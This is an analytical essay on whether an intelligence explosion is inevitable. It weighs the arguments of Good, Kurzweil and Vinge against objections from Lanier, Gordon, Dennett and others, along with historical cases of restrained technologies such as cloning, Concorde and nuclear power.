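# Is an intelligence explosion inevitable? The objections of Lanier, Gordon and Dennett, and the replies

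## The claim that an intelligence explosion must come

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, so that machine intelligence rises rapidly. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave its best-known statement in the mid-1960s. Many writers instead use the term "technological singularity" for a point at which technology changes too fast for humans to control or predict, usually because of an intelligence explosion. For decades the subject was discussed mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but by 2026 several heads of AI companies were saying publicly that the singularity had begun.

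People variously claim that an intelligence explosion is possible, likely or inevitable. Calling it possible means that nothing in logic or physics rules it out. Calling it likely gives it a probability, and usually a date. Calling it inevitable means that it will happen whatever people choose, which is a stronger claim than that it is almost certain. Someone could think an explosion 95% likely and still reject the inevitability claim, because their estimate depends on what they expect people to decide, and people could decide otherwise. Evidence against one claim may also leave another unaffected. For example, ten years of slow progress would make an early explosion less likely but wouldn't show that an explosion is impossible.

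The case for inevitability draws on separate arguments by Good, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Any one of these arguments could fail and the others could still hold.

### Good's argument from definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (usually dated to 1965 by later writers), Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded from this that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a good enough machine goes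 to work on designing a better one.

Good was certain only that an intelligence explosion would follow once someone built the machine. He was much more careful about whether anyone would build it, which he thought "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He also opened the chapter by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which suggests he thought people had a choice. Good therefore supports only part of the inevitability claim.

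The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument as a chain of three premises. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that, if there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that, if this happens too, there will be superintelligence, roughly as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he qualified every premise with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, and his examples are disaster, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might wreck the technology, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research. Chalmers grants that nothing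 in AI theory rules this out. Every premise in the most careful version of Good's argument therefore allows for people choosing to prevent the next step.

Good also assumes, without saying so, that the gains don't shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine to outdo its human designers beats them by 10 points on some scale of intelligence, its successor adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Every machine would design a better one, forever, but the total gain would never reach 20 points, so there would be no explosion.

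The time each improvement takes matters as much as its size. Chalmers quotes a schedule that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 1996, in which machines of human ability double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, because the designers themselves run on the faster computers. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, though physical limits would prevent this. If machines still designed their successors but each generation took 50 percent longer than the last, because the easy improvements were made first, the intervals would be two years, three years, then four and a half, and the tenth generation would take about 77 years.

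Good's argument requires each improvement to make the next at least as easy, so that a gain of the same proportion never takes longer than the one before. This is a claim about how hard the problems are, so no definition can establish it. Good came closest to defending it in a reply to a critic named Bowden, where he suggested that a human-level machine could be made ultraintelligent at double the cost. That covers only the first step beyond human ability. Chalmers uses the name "proportionality thesis" for a closely related assumption, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks denying it may be the most promising way to resist the whole argument. When he later replied to 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis. Even Yudkowsky, who takes the prospect of an explosion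 very seriously, turned Good's paragraph into a question about the rate of return on intelligence reinvested in making more intelligence, and listed the economics of it as an open problem.

### Kurzweil's argument from past acceleration

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as presenting the singularity as "not just likely but inevitable", and he does write that computers will inevitably match and then vastly exceed the human brain. He argues from history, using what he calls a law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He holds that in any evolutionary process, biological or technical, each stage produces more capable methods that are used to create the next, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000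 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

Exponential trends usually end, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technique, which follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it reaches its limits. But he argues that a new technique then takes over, and that the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such technique in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate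 transistors. He expected it to reach its limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

This argument assumes that a successor technology always arrives in time. Four such transitions in one industry give the assumption some support, but they are weak evidence for a law about all technology, and critics also dispute how Kurzweil drew his charts. Kurzweil himself says that brain-scale hardware is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, and that the software must also come from somewhere, preferably from copying the design of the brain. Chalmers thought software was the larger obstacle, and therefore considered hardware trends a poor guide.

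Kurzweil does state openly the premise that Good passed over. His model has two quantities, the power of computing per unit of cost, V, and the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W:

V = c₁ × W

rate of increase of W = c₂ × V

More knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Put the first line into the second and W grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too and multiplies V by it, so that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (The solution he prints, taken literally, has the square of time in the exponent and grows more slowly than this. His equation does yield the double exponential he wants.)

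The result depends on the second line, which assumes that a unit of computing adds as much to knowledge late in the process as it did early on. The result no longer holds if knowledge gets harder to find as it accumulates. Suppose, for example, that W grows at a rate proportional to its own square root, so that twice the knowledge speeds up discovery only about 1.4 times. W then rises roughly with the square of time, and there is no explosion. The twentieth-century figures for computers fit Kurzweil's version, but they don't show that the same relation holds for intelligence or for technology in general.

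### What acceleration would look like in an economy

Kurzweil applied his law to economics, where its predictions can be checked. He predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. If it started at 3.5% a year, the rate he said the US central bank then considered safe, it would reach 7% around 2010, 14% around 2020 and 28% around 2030. He cited American labour productivity as a sign that the steep part of the curve had begun. By his figures, productivity grew 1.6% a year until 1994, 2.4% a year after that, and at a rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000.

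Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. If a bakery makes 100 loaves in ten hours of work, and 110 in the same time a year later, its labour productivity has risen 10%. The bakers may have found a better method, or the owner may have bought a second oven. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is meant to separate these two causes. To calculate its growth, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of costs, add the results, and subtract the total from the growth of output. Suppose output grows 3%, hours worked 1% and capital 3%, with weights of two thirds for labour and one third for capital. Labour productivity has grown about 2%. The combined inputs have grown about 1.7%, which leaves about 1.3% for TFP growth. Economists often use this remainder as a measure of innovation because extra hours and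 equipment don't account for it, but it also includes measurement errors.

Small differences in these rates matter a great deal because growth compounds. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at 2.8% and in about 50 at 1.4%. Over a century, it grows nearly sixteenfold at the first rate and about fourfold at the second. Growth at a constant 2.8% is already exponential, but it can continue for generations without a singularity. Kurzweil's argument requires the rate itself to rise, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. A fall from 2.8% to 1.4% would make each doubling take longer.

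In case the official figures proved disappointing, he argued in advance that they understate productivity growth. In his view, statisticians miss much of the improvement in the quality of goods and so overstate inflation by at least one percentage point a year. He may be right that growth is higher than reported. But the error could hide an acceleration only if it grew over time, because an error of the same size every year lowers measured growth equally in every decade.

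### Vinge's argument from competition

Good gave no reason why people must build the machine, and there is none to be found in a curve. Vinge (1993) tried to supply one in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. He said the sign of this would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, as engineers failed to automate the design of ever more complex chips. His claim of inevitability is therefore conditional, that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every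 advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Even governments that understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it would press on. He thought a ban on thinking machines would not be enough either, because superhuman intelligence could also come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

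Simple arithmetic shows why the argument has force. Suppose twenty organisations are able to build the machine, and each is 95% likely to abstain. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty abstain is only about 36%. But if only three organisations are able to build it, the chance rises to 86%. Organisations also need not decide independently. A treaty with inspections, a shared supplier of some scarce part, or a shared fear could lead them all to hold back. Vinge's argument therefore assumes that each advance benefits whoever makes it, even when it endangers everybody, and that no arrangement can bind everyone able to make it. Both assumptions are about people and institutions, so the history of other technologies is more relevant to them than computer science is.

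Kurzweil relies on the same argument when he asks what could stop his curve. He says that stopping it would mean repealing capitalism, and that giving up whole fields of research would only drive them underground, into less responsible hands. Yet he endorses narrower limits, such as a proposed rule among nanotechnologists against devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. If a rule like that can hold against competition, then competition doesn't settle everything, and the dispute becomes one about which rules can hold. Vinge also calls the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness, but adds that people initiate it and are free to set the initial conditions. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky founded, took a similar line. It wrote that it didn't know exactly when the explosion would occur, as if only the date were in doubt,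 but it also described the outcome as open enough to be worth trying to influence.

### Where the three critics disagree

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer, disputes the claim that people have no choice about an intelligence explosion. He holds that people decide what technology does. If he is right, people create the competitive pressure that Vinge describes and could change it. His objection does not imply that an ultraintelligent machine is impossible, or even unlikely.

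The economist Robert J. Gordon disputes that progress is accelerating. His figures for the United States show that productivity growth slowed after 1970, in the decades when computers improved fastest. This counts against Kurzweil's inference from progress in computing to progress in general. It counts less directly against Good's argument, because no ultraintelligent machine existed in the years Gordon measured.

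The philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection is about which danger to worry about. He can grant that superintelligence is possible and still think that attention to it is misplaced, because handing authority to machines that do not merit it is a nearer danger. People could make that mistake with ordinary machines, whether or not an intelligence explosion ever comes.

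## Jaron Lanier's argument that people, not technology, decide

Lanier, who works in the computer industry, argues against the claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable. His company VPL Research developed virtual reality products in the 1980s, and he now works at Microsoft. According to The Singju Post's *StarTalk* (2026), the transcript of a podcast interview, he is allowed to criticise Microsoft in public if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for it. He enjoys AI research and has done some himself, but he objects to the story that technologists tell about where it leads. His reasons have changed a lot since 2000, and some have held up much better than others.

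### The beliefs behind the prediction

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) used the name "cybernetic totalism" for a set of beliefs he found widespread among his friends and colleagues. Cybernetic totalists hold that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is either unreal or unimportant. They think something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture. They expect faster hardware to make information systems better as well as bigger, and computers to become so powerful, perhaps around 2020, that being human becomes impossible or means something quite different.

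That last belief is a version of the technological singularity, and Lanier thought it followed from the others. If a person is a pattern of information, a computer could hold that pattern too. If evolution explains creativity, programs could evolve intelligence without anyone understanding it. And if quality improves as fast as hardware, this will happen soon. Lanier disputed all of this, but he asked readers to judge his case against the singularity separately from his views about minds. They can do so because that case is mostly about engineering.

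Lanier called Daniel Dennett a cybernetic totalist. By Lanier's account, Dennett argued in their debates that humans are specialised computers, and that experience is an illusion that arises because one part of the machine has to model the rest. Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience. But he said he had no idea what Dennett thought of the singularity, and couldn't imagine him speculating about tiny robots taking over the planet.

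Lanier also thought that belief in AI was already doing harm. In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if a human judge can't tell it from a person. Lanier pointed out that a computer might pass because the human has become less intelligent. He thought this happened every day, as people adapted to bad software and credited it with judgment. For example, Americans borrowed money they didn't need because simple credit-rating programs rewarded borrowing.

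### Fast hardware and brittle software

Lanier accepted that hardware was improving exponentially, with speed for a given cost doubling about every year and a half. But an intelligence explosion needs a program that can design its own successor, and he saw no evidence that people could write one. The alternative was to let software evolve. After more than a decade of research, that approach had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general.

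Lanier thought ordinary software was, if anything, getting worse. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, but the same job ran overnight.

Part of his explanation was that making a problem twice as large often makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. If a program has to compare every file on a disk with every other file, twice as many files need about four times as many comparisons. If the number of files and the speed of the computer both double every 18 months, the job takes twice as long after 18 months and about 100 times as long after ten years. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates, so one holds up the rest. On Lanier's laptop, disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which the computer could read the disk.

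The rest of his explanation was what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small mistake can stop a whole program. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to change, and new code has to fit it exactly. Lanier later wrote in *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that no other structure of information in human experience has this brittleness.

Some of his colleagues hoped that a program might escape these limits by rewriting itself. For instance, a neural network might grow large enough on fast hardware to have an insight and replace its own operating system. Lanier replied that, in every known case, the parts of a system that change fast can't change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

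Lanier didn't claim to have proved that software must stay bad. He said that if the singularity scenarios had any credibility, the most important question about humanity's future was whether software is unwieldy by nature or only through human error. If the next half century of software resembled the last, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where nearly everyone alive would work at keeping computers running.

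At the end of the essay, Lanier agreed that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes, but he held that individual people doing specific things would be responsible for them. He applied this to the fear that microscopic robots might take over. He thought the robots would either run old software, evolve as slowly as living things do, or do new things soon but depend on humans, and that humans would stay in control in each case. He left out robots that do new things soon and don't depend on humans, and only his argument that software is brittle rules them out. So in 2000, his confidence that people would remain in control rested partly on a forecast about software.

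### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil's case for the singularity relies on charts as well as computer speeds, and Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) criticizes the charts. The two men had just spoken one after the other at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil showed a curve running from events like the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal appeared, to modern technology. Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit the curve he wanted. Someone else could pick Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was bound to wind down.

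His best example was moral progress. He remembered the 1960s as a time when social change seemed to be speeding up without limit. American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle and the movements that followed brought real changes. A chart of them would have risen ever more steeply towards a singularity in about 1969, but the singularity didn't come.

Lanier also gave an example of a trend that continued while the prediction based on it failed. In 1966, *Time* magazine forecast that by 2000 nobody in America would need to work for a living. Productivity kept rising exponentially, but people went on working. Lanier suggested that the reasons included unequal wealth, dependence on cars and freeways, and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit. These are all social arrangements, so the example supports his view about human agency as well as his doubts about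 charts.

Later critics made related points about the shape of the curves. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials, which are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but levels off at 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and about 31, after ten at 1,024 and about 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and about 970. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that a singularity looks near from anywhere on an exponential curve, because past growth always looks flat beside the growth to come. People drawing the same curve in 1900 and in 2000 would each see it bend upwards at about their own date.

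### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied to nearly all of Lanier's points. He complained that much of Lanier's case consisted of anecdotes and engineering frustrations, and he attributed this to "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulties in one's own work. He gave the example of the human genome. In 1985, biochemists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and a plan to finish in 15 years seemed absurd to them because at that pace the job would take 10,000 years. But if the amount transcribed doubles every year, the work ends in the fourteenth year.

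Kurzweil defended his charts by saying that adding more points made the exponential trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really thought that a calculating device from 1901 gave better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, because speed per dollar can be measured. It is a much weaker defence of the chart that runs from the Cambrian explosion to modern technology, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Lanier had also used dinosaurs as a warning, because they grew larger for a time and then stopped. Kurzweil replied that being bigger isn't always an advantage to an animal, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage.

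Lanier used cars and freeways as his example of "lock-in", where a large system becomes too costly to replace. Kurzweil pointed to the internet, which kept expanding despite its enormous infrastructure. He thought transport had stalled because communication was meeting the same needs, but he offered little evidence for this apart from his own organisation's virtual meetings.

Kurzweil denied that complex software has to be brittle, and pointed to the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care. He also argued that software had improved. A speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, and by 2001 a much better one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50. If computers still felt slow, he argued, it was mainly because users kept demanding that they do more. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six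 years, while the value of computer hardware doubled about every year. Over thirty years, those rates would improve software development 32-fold and hardware about a billionfold, so Kurzweil conceded more to Lanier than it may seem.

Kurzweil's main answer, however, was that people could copy the brain instead of writing the software of intelligence from scratch. Lloyd Watts, a researcher he cites, had already built working models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He thought engineers could also use "self-organizing" methods such as neural networks, which develop complex behaviour that no programmer specified. By his estimate, the useful information in the human genome came to only 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, so a fairly short set of instructions is evidently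 enough to produce a brain.

Kurzweil also corrected the dates. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and the singularity to come perhaps in 2040 or 2050. Lanier's greatest fear was that the rich would use new technology to become almost a separate species. Kurzweil thought prices would fall too fast for that to happen.

Kurzweil conceded much about inevitability. He wrote that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable, and that only the continued exponential pace of evolution was. He thought Lanier would agree that our destiny is in our hands, but he counted technology as part of "our hands". Lanier's whole argument depends on distinguishing people from technology. If technology is among the things that decide, saying that people are in charge no longer rules out the possibility that machines are.

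### How the software argument looks in 2026

Lanier's prediction about software has proved wrong, though not quite in the way Kurzweil expected. By 2026, AI systems write, test and repair working programs from instructions in ordinary English. They also cope with misspelt and vague requests, a flexibility that Lanier thought software couldn't have. Developers produced these abilities by training very large neural networks on huge collections of text and code, not by writing them line by line. This is close to the self-organising methods that Kurzweil mentioned, but it didn't require scanning and copying brains first. The training also takes enormous computing power, so better hardware did improve the quality of software. Lanier's condition, that the next half century of software should resemble the last, failed within about 25 years.

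Some of his argument still holds. The programs that AI systems write are ordinary programs, and one wrong line can still break them. Producing code faster doesn't by itself make a large system easier to understand or safer to change, and it may only fill the system with old code sooner. Designing a better AI system also takes more than programming, because someone or something has to decide which ideas to test and judge the results. AI coding systems have refuted the claim that software can't improve much as hardware improves, but they haven't shown that every obstacle to self-improvement is gone.

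If Lanier had been right that software is brittle, an intelligence explosion would have been a long way off, if it happened at all, but people would have been no freer to prevent it. Since he was wrong about software, he has lost his technical reason for expecting people to stay in control.

### The people behind the machines

By 2013, when he published *Who Owns the Future?*, Lanier was talking less about bad software and more about the people whose work the machines use. Dice's *An Internet Pioneer Is Worried About the Future* (2013) quotes him complaining that people were making great fortunes by shrinking the economy. He blamed "the fantasy that technology is getting smart and standing on its own, without people" rather than an evil scheme.

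His standard example, set out in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), is automatic translation. Researchers spent three decades looking for a compact set of rules that could turn one language into another, and failed. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching phrases against a vast collection of existing human translations. Because slang and current events change, the services need fresh examples every day, which they take from millions of translators who don't know about it and aren't paid. New technology often makes a trade obsolete, as cars did with buggy whips, but Lanier argued that translators are different because the services still depend on their work, and that their pay falls only because the companies present the output as the machine's own work.

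Lanier wants companies to pay for this material. He told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that the price should come from a "what-if" calculation of how much less a service would be worth if one person's data had never existed. If a translation service is worth $10 million but would be worth $9,999,000 without one translator's book, her contribution is worth $1,000. The method can undervalue contributors who can replace each other. If two translators each supplied an equally good version of the same book, removing either one changes nothing, so both contributions are valued at zero, even though the service would suffer if both were removed.

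In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier extends the complaint to the inevitability claim. He describes a wealthy and influential subculture that has long promoted a "historical determinism", the view that people are bound to build computers that surpass them and take over. He compares it to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god while the priests benefit. He also rejects the argument that understanding of the brain will soon be complete because it is growing exponentially. Lanier replies that accelerating toward a goal doesn't show you will reach it soon if you don't know how far away it is.

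In the same essay, Lanier imagines cheap printed drones that can kill people, sent out either by teenagers or terrorists or by an AI system. He thinks it makes little difference which, because the harm comes from the drones, and society has to control those either way. This argument is fair for a weapon that already exists, but it works less well for a machine that could invent a weapon nobody had thought to control, which is what an intelligence explosion would produce. Lanier set that possibility aside because no algorithm in 2014 was good enough even to run the drones.

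Lanier still argues that people decide, but he has dropped most of his technical doubts. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarises his 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "There Is No A.I.". He proposes treating a large AI model as a collaboration among everyone whose text and images went into it, and explaining its output by tracing which contributions influenced it most. Despite the essay's title, he is worried about AI, and he told UnHerd that people could destroy themselves with the new technologies. He argued that treating AI as an alien intelligence makes people think they have fewer choices and tends to paralyse them. Existential Hope's *The best AI future nobody is talking about* introduces a May 2026 podcast in which he imagines new classes of creative people earning money from what they contribute to AI, rather than the new classes of obsolete people that others foresee.

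### What bears on inevitability

Lanier's writings mix a factual claim that people build the technology, a political claim that belief in inevitability takes responsibility and pay away from people, and a metaphysical claim that machines are not persons. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

Whether machines are persons has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is inevitable. Lanier admits that his refusal to grant computers the moral standing of people ultimately rests on faith. But a machine with no inner life might still design a better machine, and Good defines ultraintelligence only by what a machine can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, said in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that whether AI systems are truly self-aware is "not load-bearing" for him. He worries because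 what happens inside them is too complex for anyone to fully explain or predict.

People do build the technology. They fund the research, put up the buildings and supply the data. This counts against the crudest kind of technological determinism, which holds that machines advance by themselves. But it doesn't follow that people control the result, because large numbers of people can together produce something that none of them intended or can stop.

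The claim about responsibility and pay is mostly about the effects of a belief, and a belief can have bad effects and still be true. Translators might deserve payment even if an intelligence explosion were certain. But one part of the claim bears directly on inevitability. In 2000, Lanier called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". In a bank run, depositors who think the bank is sure to fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail. If belief in the singularity helps to bring it about in the same way, then the outcome depends on what people believe and isn't inevitable. Lanier asserts this mechanism without demonstrating it. Talk of inevitability plausibly attracts money and recruits to AI companies, but he doesn't estimate how much slower progress would be without it.

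Lanier's recent statements on responsibility are about morality and law. TechRadar's *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI* quotes him as saying that he doesn't care how autonomous an AI system is, because "some human has to be responsible for what it does". In 2000, he wrote that machine autonomy was no different from people giving up responsibility. The newer claim is easier to defend because it would hold even for a machine that acted entirely on its own, just as the law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite the owner didn't choose. But because the claim doesn't depend on people having control, it can't show that they will keep it.

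### Simultaneous invention

A determinist can accept that people make every decision and still think the result is predictable. For example, each driver freely decides when to leave in the morning, but the roads still fill at about eight o'clock.

The best evidence that technology works like this is how often several people invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Kelly (2010), who also criticised Kurzweil's charts, says in *Convergence* that such coincidences are common in every field of technology. He suggests that if we could replay history, much the same inventions might appear in much the same order, with the inventors as conduits for something that was coming anyway. If we apply Lanier's own what-if calculation and take away Hall, Héroult still invents the process.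 Both men acted freely, but neither was necessary to the invention, so showing that people did the inventing doesn't show that any of them could have prevented it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this reasoning to AI. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that machines that can fully replace workers will "inevitably" come, because such machines will be far more useful than tools that only assist people. They think the only real choice is whether to speed this up or leave it to others.

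They support this with history. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Their modern example is OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They estimate that enough computing power to train such a model became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They concede that people have restrained some technologies, such as nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. When a technology gives a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no substitute, as with nuclear weapons, they think efforts to prevent it will fail.

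Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied later that month in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that the Romans made excellent concrete but the knowledge was then lost for centuries. If a determinist answers that wheels and concrete eventually reached everybody, Drago says, no evidence could count against the theory. He also notes that the essay he is answering narrows its claim from technologies in general to those that give a decisive advantage. Substitutes can also be developed, as wind and solar power were. They were once too expensive to replace fossil fuels, but governments and investors paid to develop them until they could compete.

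Drago's historical examples are weaker than they look. They show that a society can pass over a useful invention, but the Aztecs had no rivals with carts, whereas countries developing AI today compete with one another. His point about substitutes is stronger because it describes a way to change what competitors want to build. That approach would help only if AI that assists people could be made about as profitable as AI that replaces them, which he says would be difficult.

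Simultaneous invention also does not prove that a technology was inevitable. Hall and Héroult worked in similar economies, with much the same science and demand for cheap metal. That both found the process in 1886 suggests it was within reach at the time, not that it would have appeared under any laws or in any kind of society. People also notice inventions that were made twice, while those that nobody pursued leave no record. Nor does the fact that many people independently pursue a goal show that it is possible, since many have tried to build a perpetual motion machine and none has succeeded. The argument for an intelligence explosion therefore needs a separate reason to think that machines can keep improving themselves ever faster.

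Most importantly, a predictable result may still be avoidable. A city can shift its rush hour by charging drivers who arrive at eight, and governments have made bank runs rarer by insuring deposits. In both cases, people remain as predictable as before, but the policy changes their incentives. Barnett and his co-founders think this can't work for AI, because any country that holds back will quickly fall behind. This is Vinge's argument from competition again, and actual cases of restraint test it better than counting inventors does.

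Even a determinist can reject Mechanize's conclusion. Mechanize's essay compares humanity to a stream that must end up on the valley floor. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist", points out that plenty of water isn't there, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. How an inevitable change happens also matters. The writer thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Faster automation would leave less time to prepare, so those who choose to speed it up need a better justification than that it was coming anyway.

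## Technologies held back, and the AI pauses of 2026

People have sometimes given up technologies they knew how to build, in some cases for decades. If competition always defeats restraint, as Vinge argued, such cases should be rare and brief. How relevant they are to AI depends on what people gave up and what a rival could have gained by carrying on.

### Cloning, Concorde and nuclear power

In 1997, researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Governments quickly moved to prevent human cloning. President Clinton barred federal funding for it that year, the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The US Congress never passed a ban, and the United Nations agreed only on a non-binding declaration. Even so, almost thirty years later nobody has produced a confirmed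 human clone, although Chinese scientists have cloned monkeys and companies clone pet dogs.

The bans on human cloning met little resistance because few people had a reason to break them. The Roslin team needed 277 attempts to get one lamb, and a doctor who tried the same with people would cause many miscarriages and probably some very ill babies. Infertile couples have safer treatments, and an army would have to wait eighteen years for a cloned soldier. A similar rule against gene-edited babies failed as soon as one capable person wanted to break it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Nearly all specialists opposed this, and a court later sent him to prison.

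Supersonic airliners had stronger backing. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's design in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land because of the noise. Britain and France flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen entered airline service because they burned a lot of fuel and had few routes. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since then. That may change, because President Trump told the aviation agency in 2025 to lift its ban and at least one American company is working on a new airliner. Air forces never stopped flying supersonic aircraft, because the speed gave them a military advantage and they didn't have to attract paying passengers.

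Some countries gave up nuclear plants that already worked or were ready to. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters rejected it in November 1978 by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it has never run. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Here, there was profit in continuing, and the German government agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion for making them shut reactors early. But Austria could build a coal-fired station instead, and France and China kept their reactors, so these decisions stopped nuclear power only in the countries that made them.

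A determinist can explain all of these cases. Hardly anyone needed human clones, supersonic tickets cost too much, and countries without reactors had other fuels. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize already give this last explanation for nuclear power. To count against their view, a technology would have to give a large advantage, have no good substitute, and stay unused for decades although several rivals could have built it, and none of the three meets all these conditions.

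Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because they might have given a military advantage. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and an international treaty banned such weapons in 1972 but provided for no inspections. Most countries seem to have kept to it, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest programme in the world. The United States also gave up less than it might seem, since it still had nuclear weapons. The case suggests that a country can give up a weapon on its own when it has another, and that a treaty without inspections may not restrain its most important rival.

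### Two readings of the same history

The journalist Garrison Lovely draws a more hopeful conclusion from such cases in a *Guardian* essay, reposted by QOSHE as *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). He argues that technology comes from deliberate choices, which are motivated by powerful forces but which people have reshaped before. He is responding to claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is inevitable. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", adapting a remark by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Some enthusiasts go further and argue that AGI's arrival follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

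One of his examples is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers. The halt lasted until a conference in early 1975, after which research resumed under safety rules and grew into a large industry. This is a good precedent for a field slowing itself down but a poor one for a field stopping, because the biologists always meant to resume.

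In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about how far back in history to look for a trend and whether to expect it to continue. Their oldest example is the historian Henry Adams, who used the doubling of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have made the same kind of mistake. In 2005, Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but it has reached about 92% in the United States.

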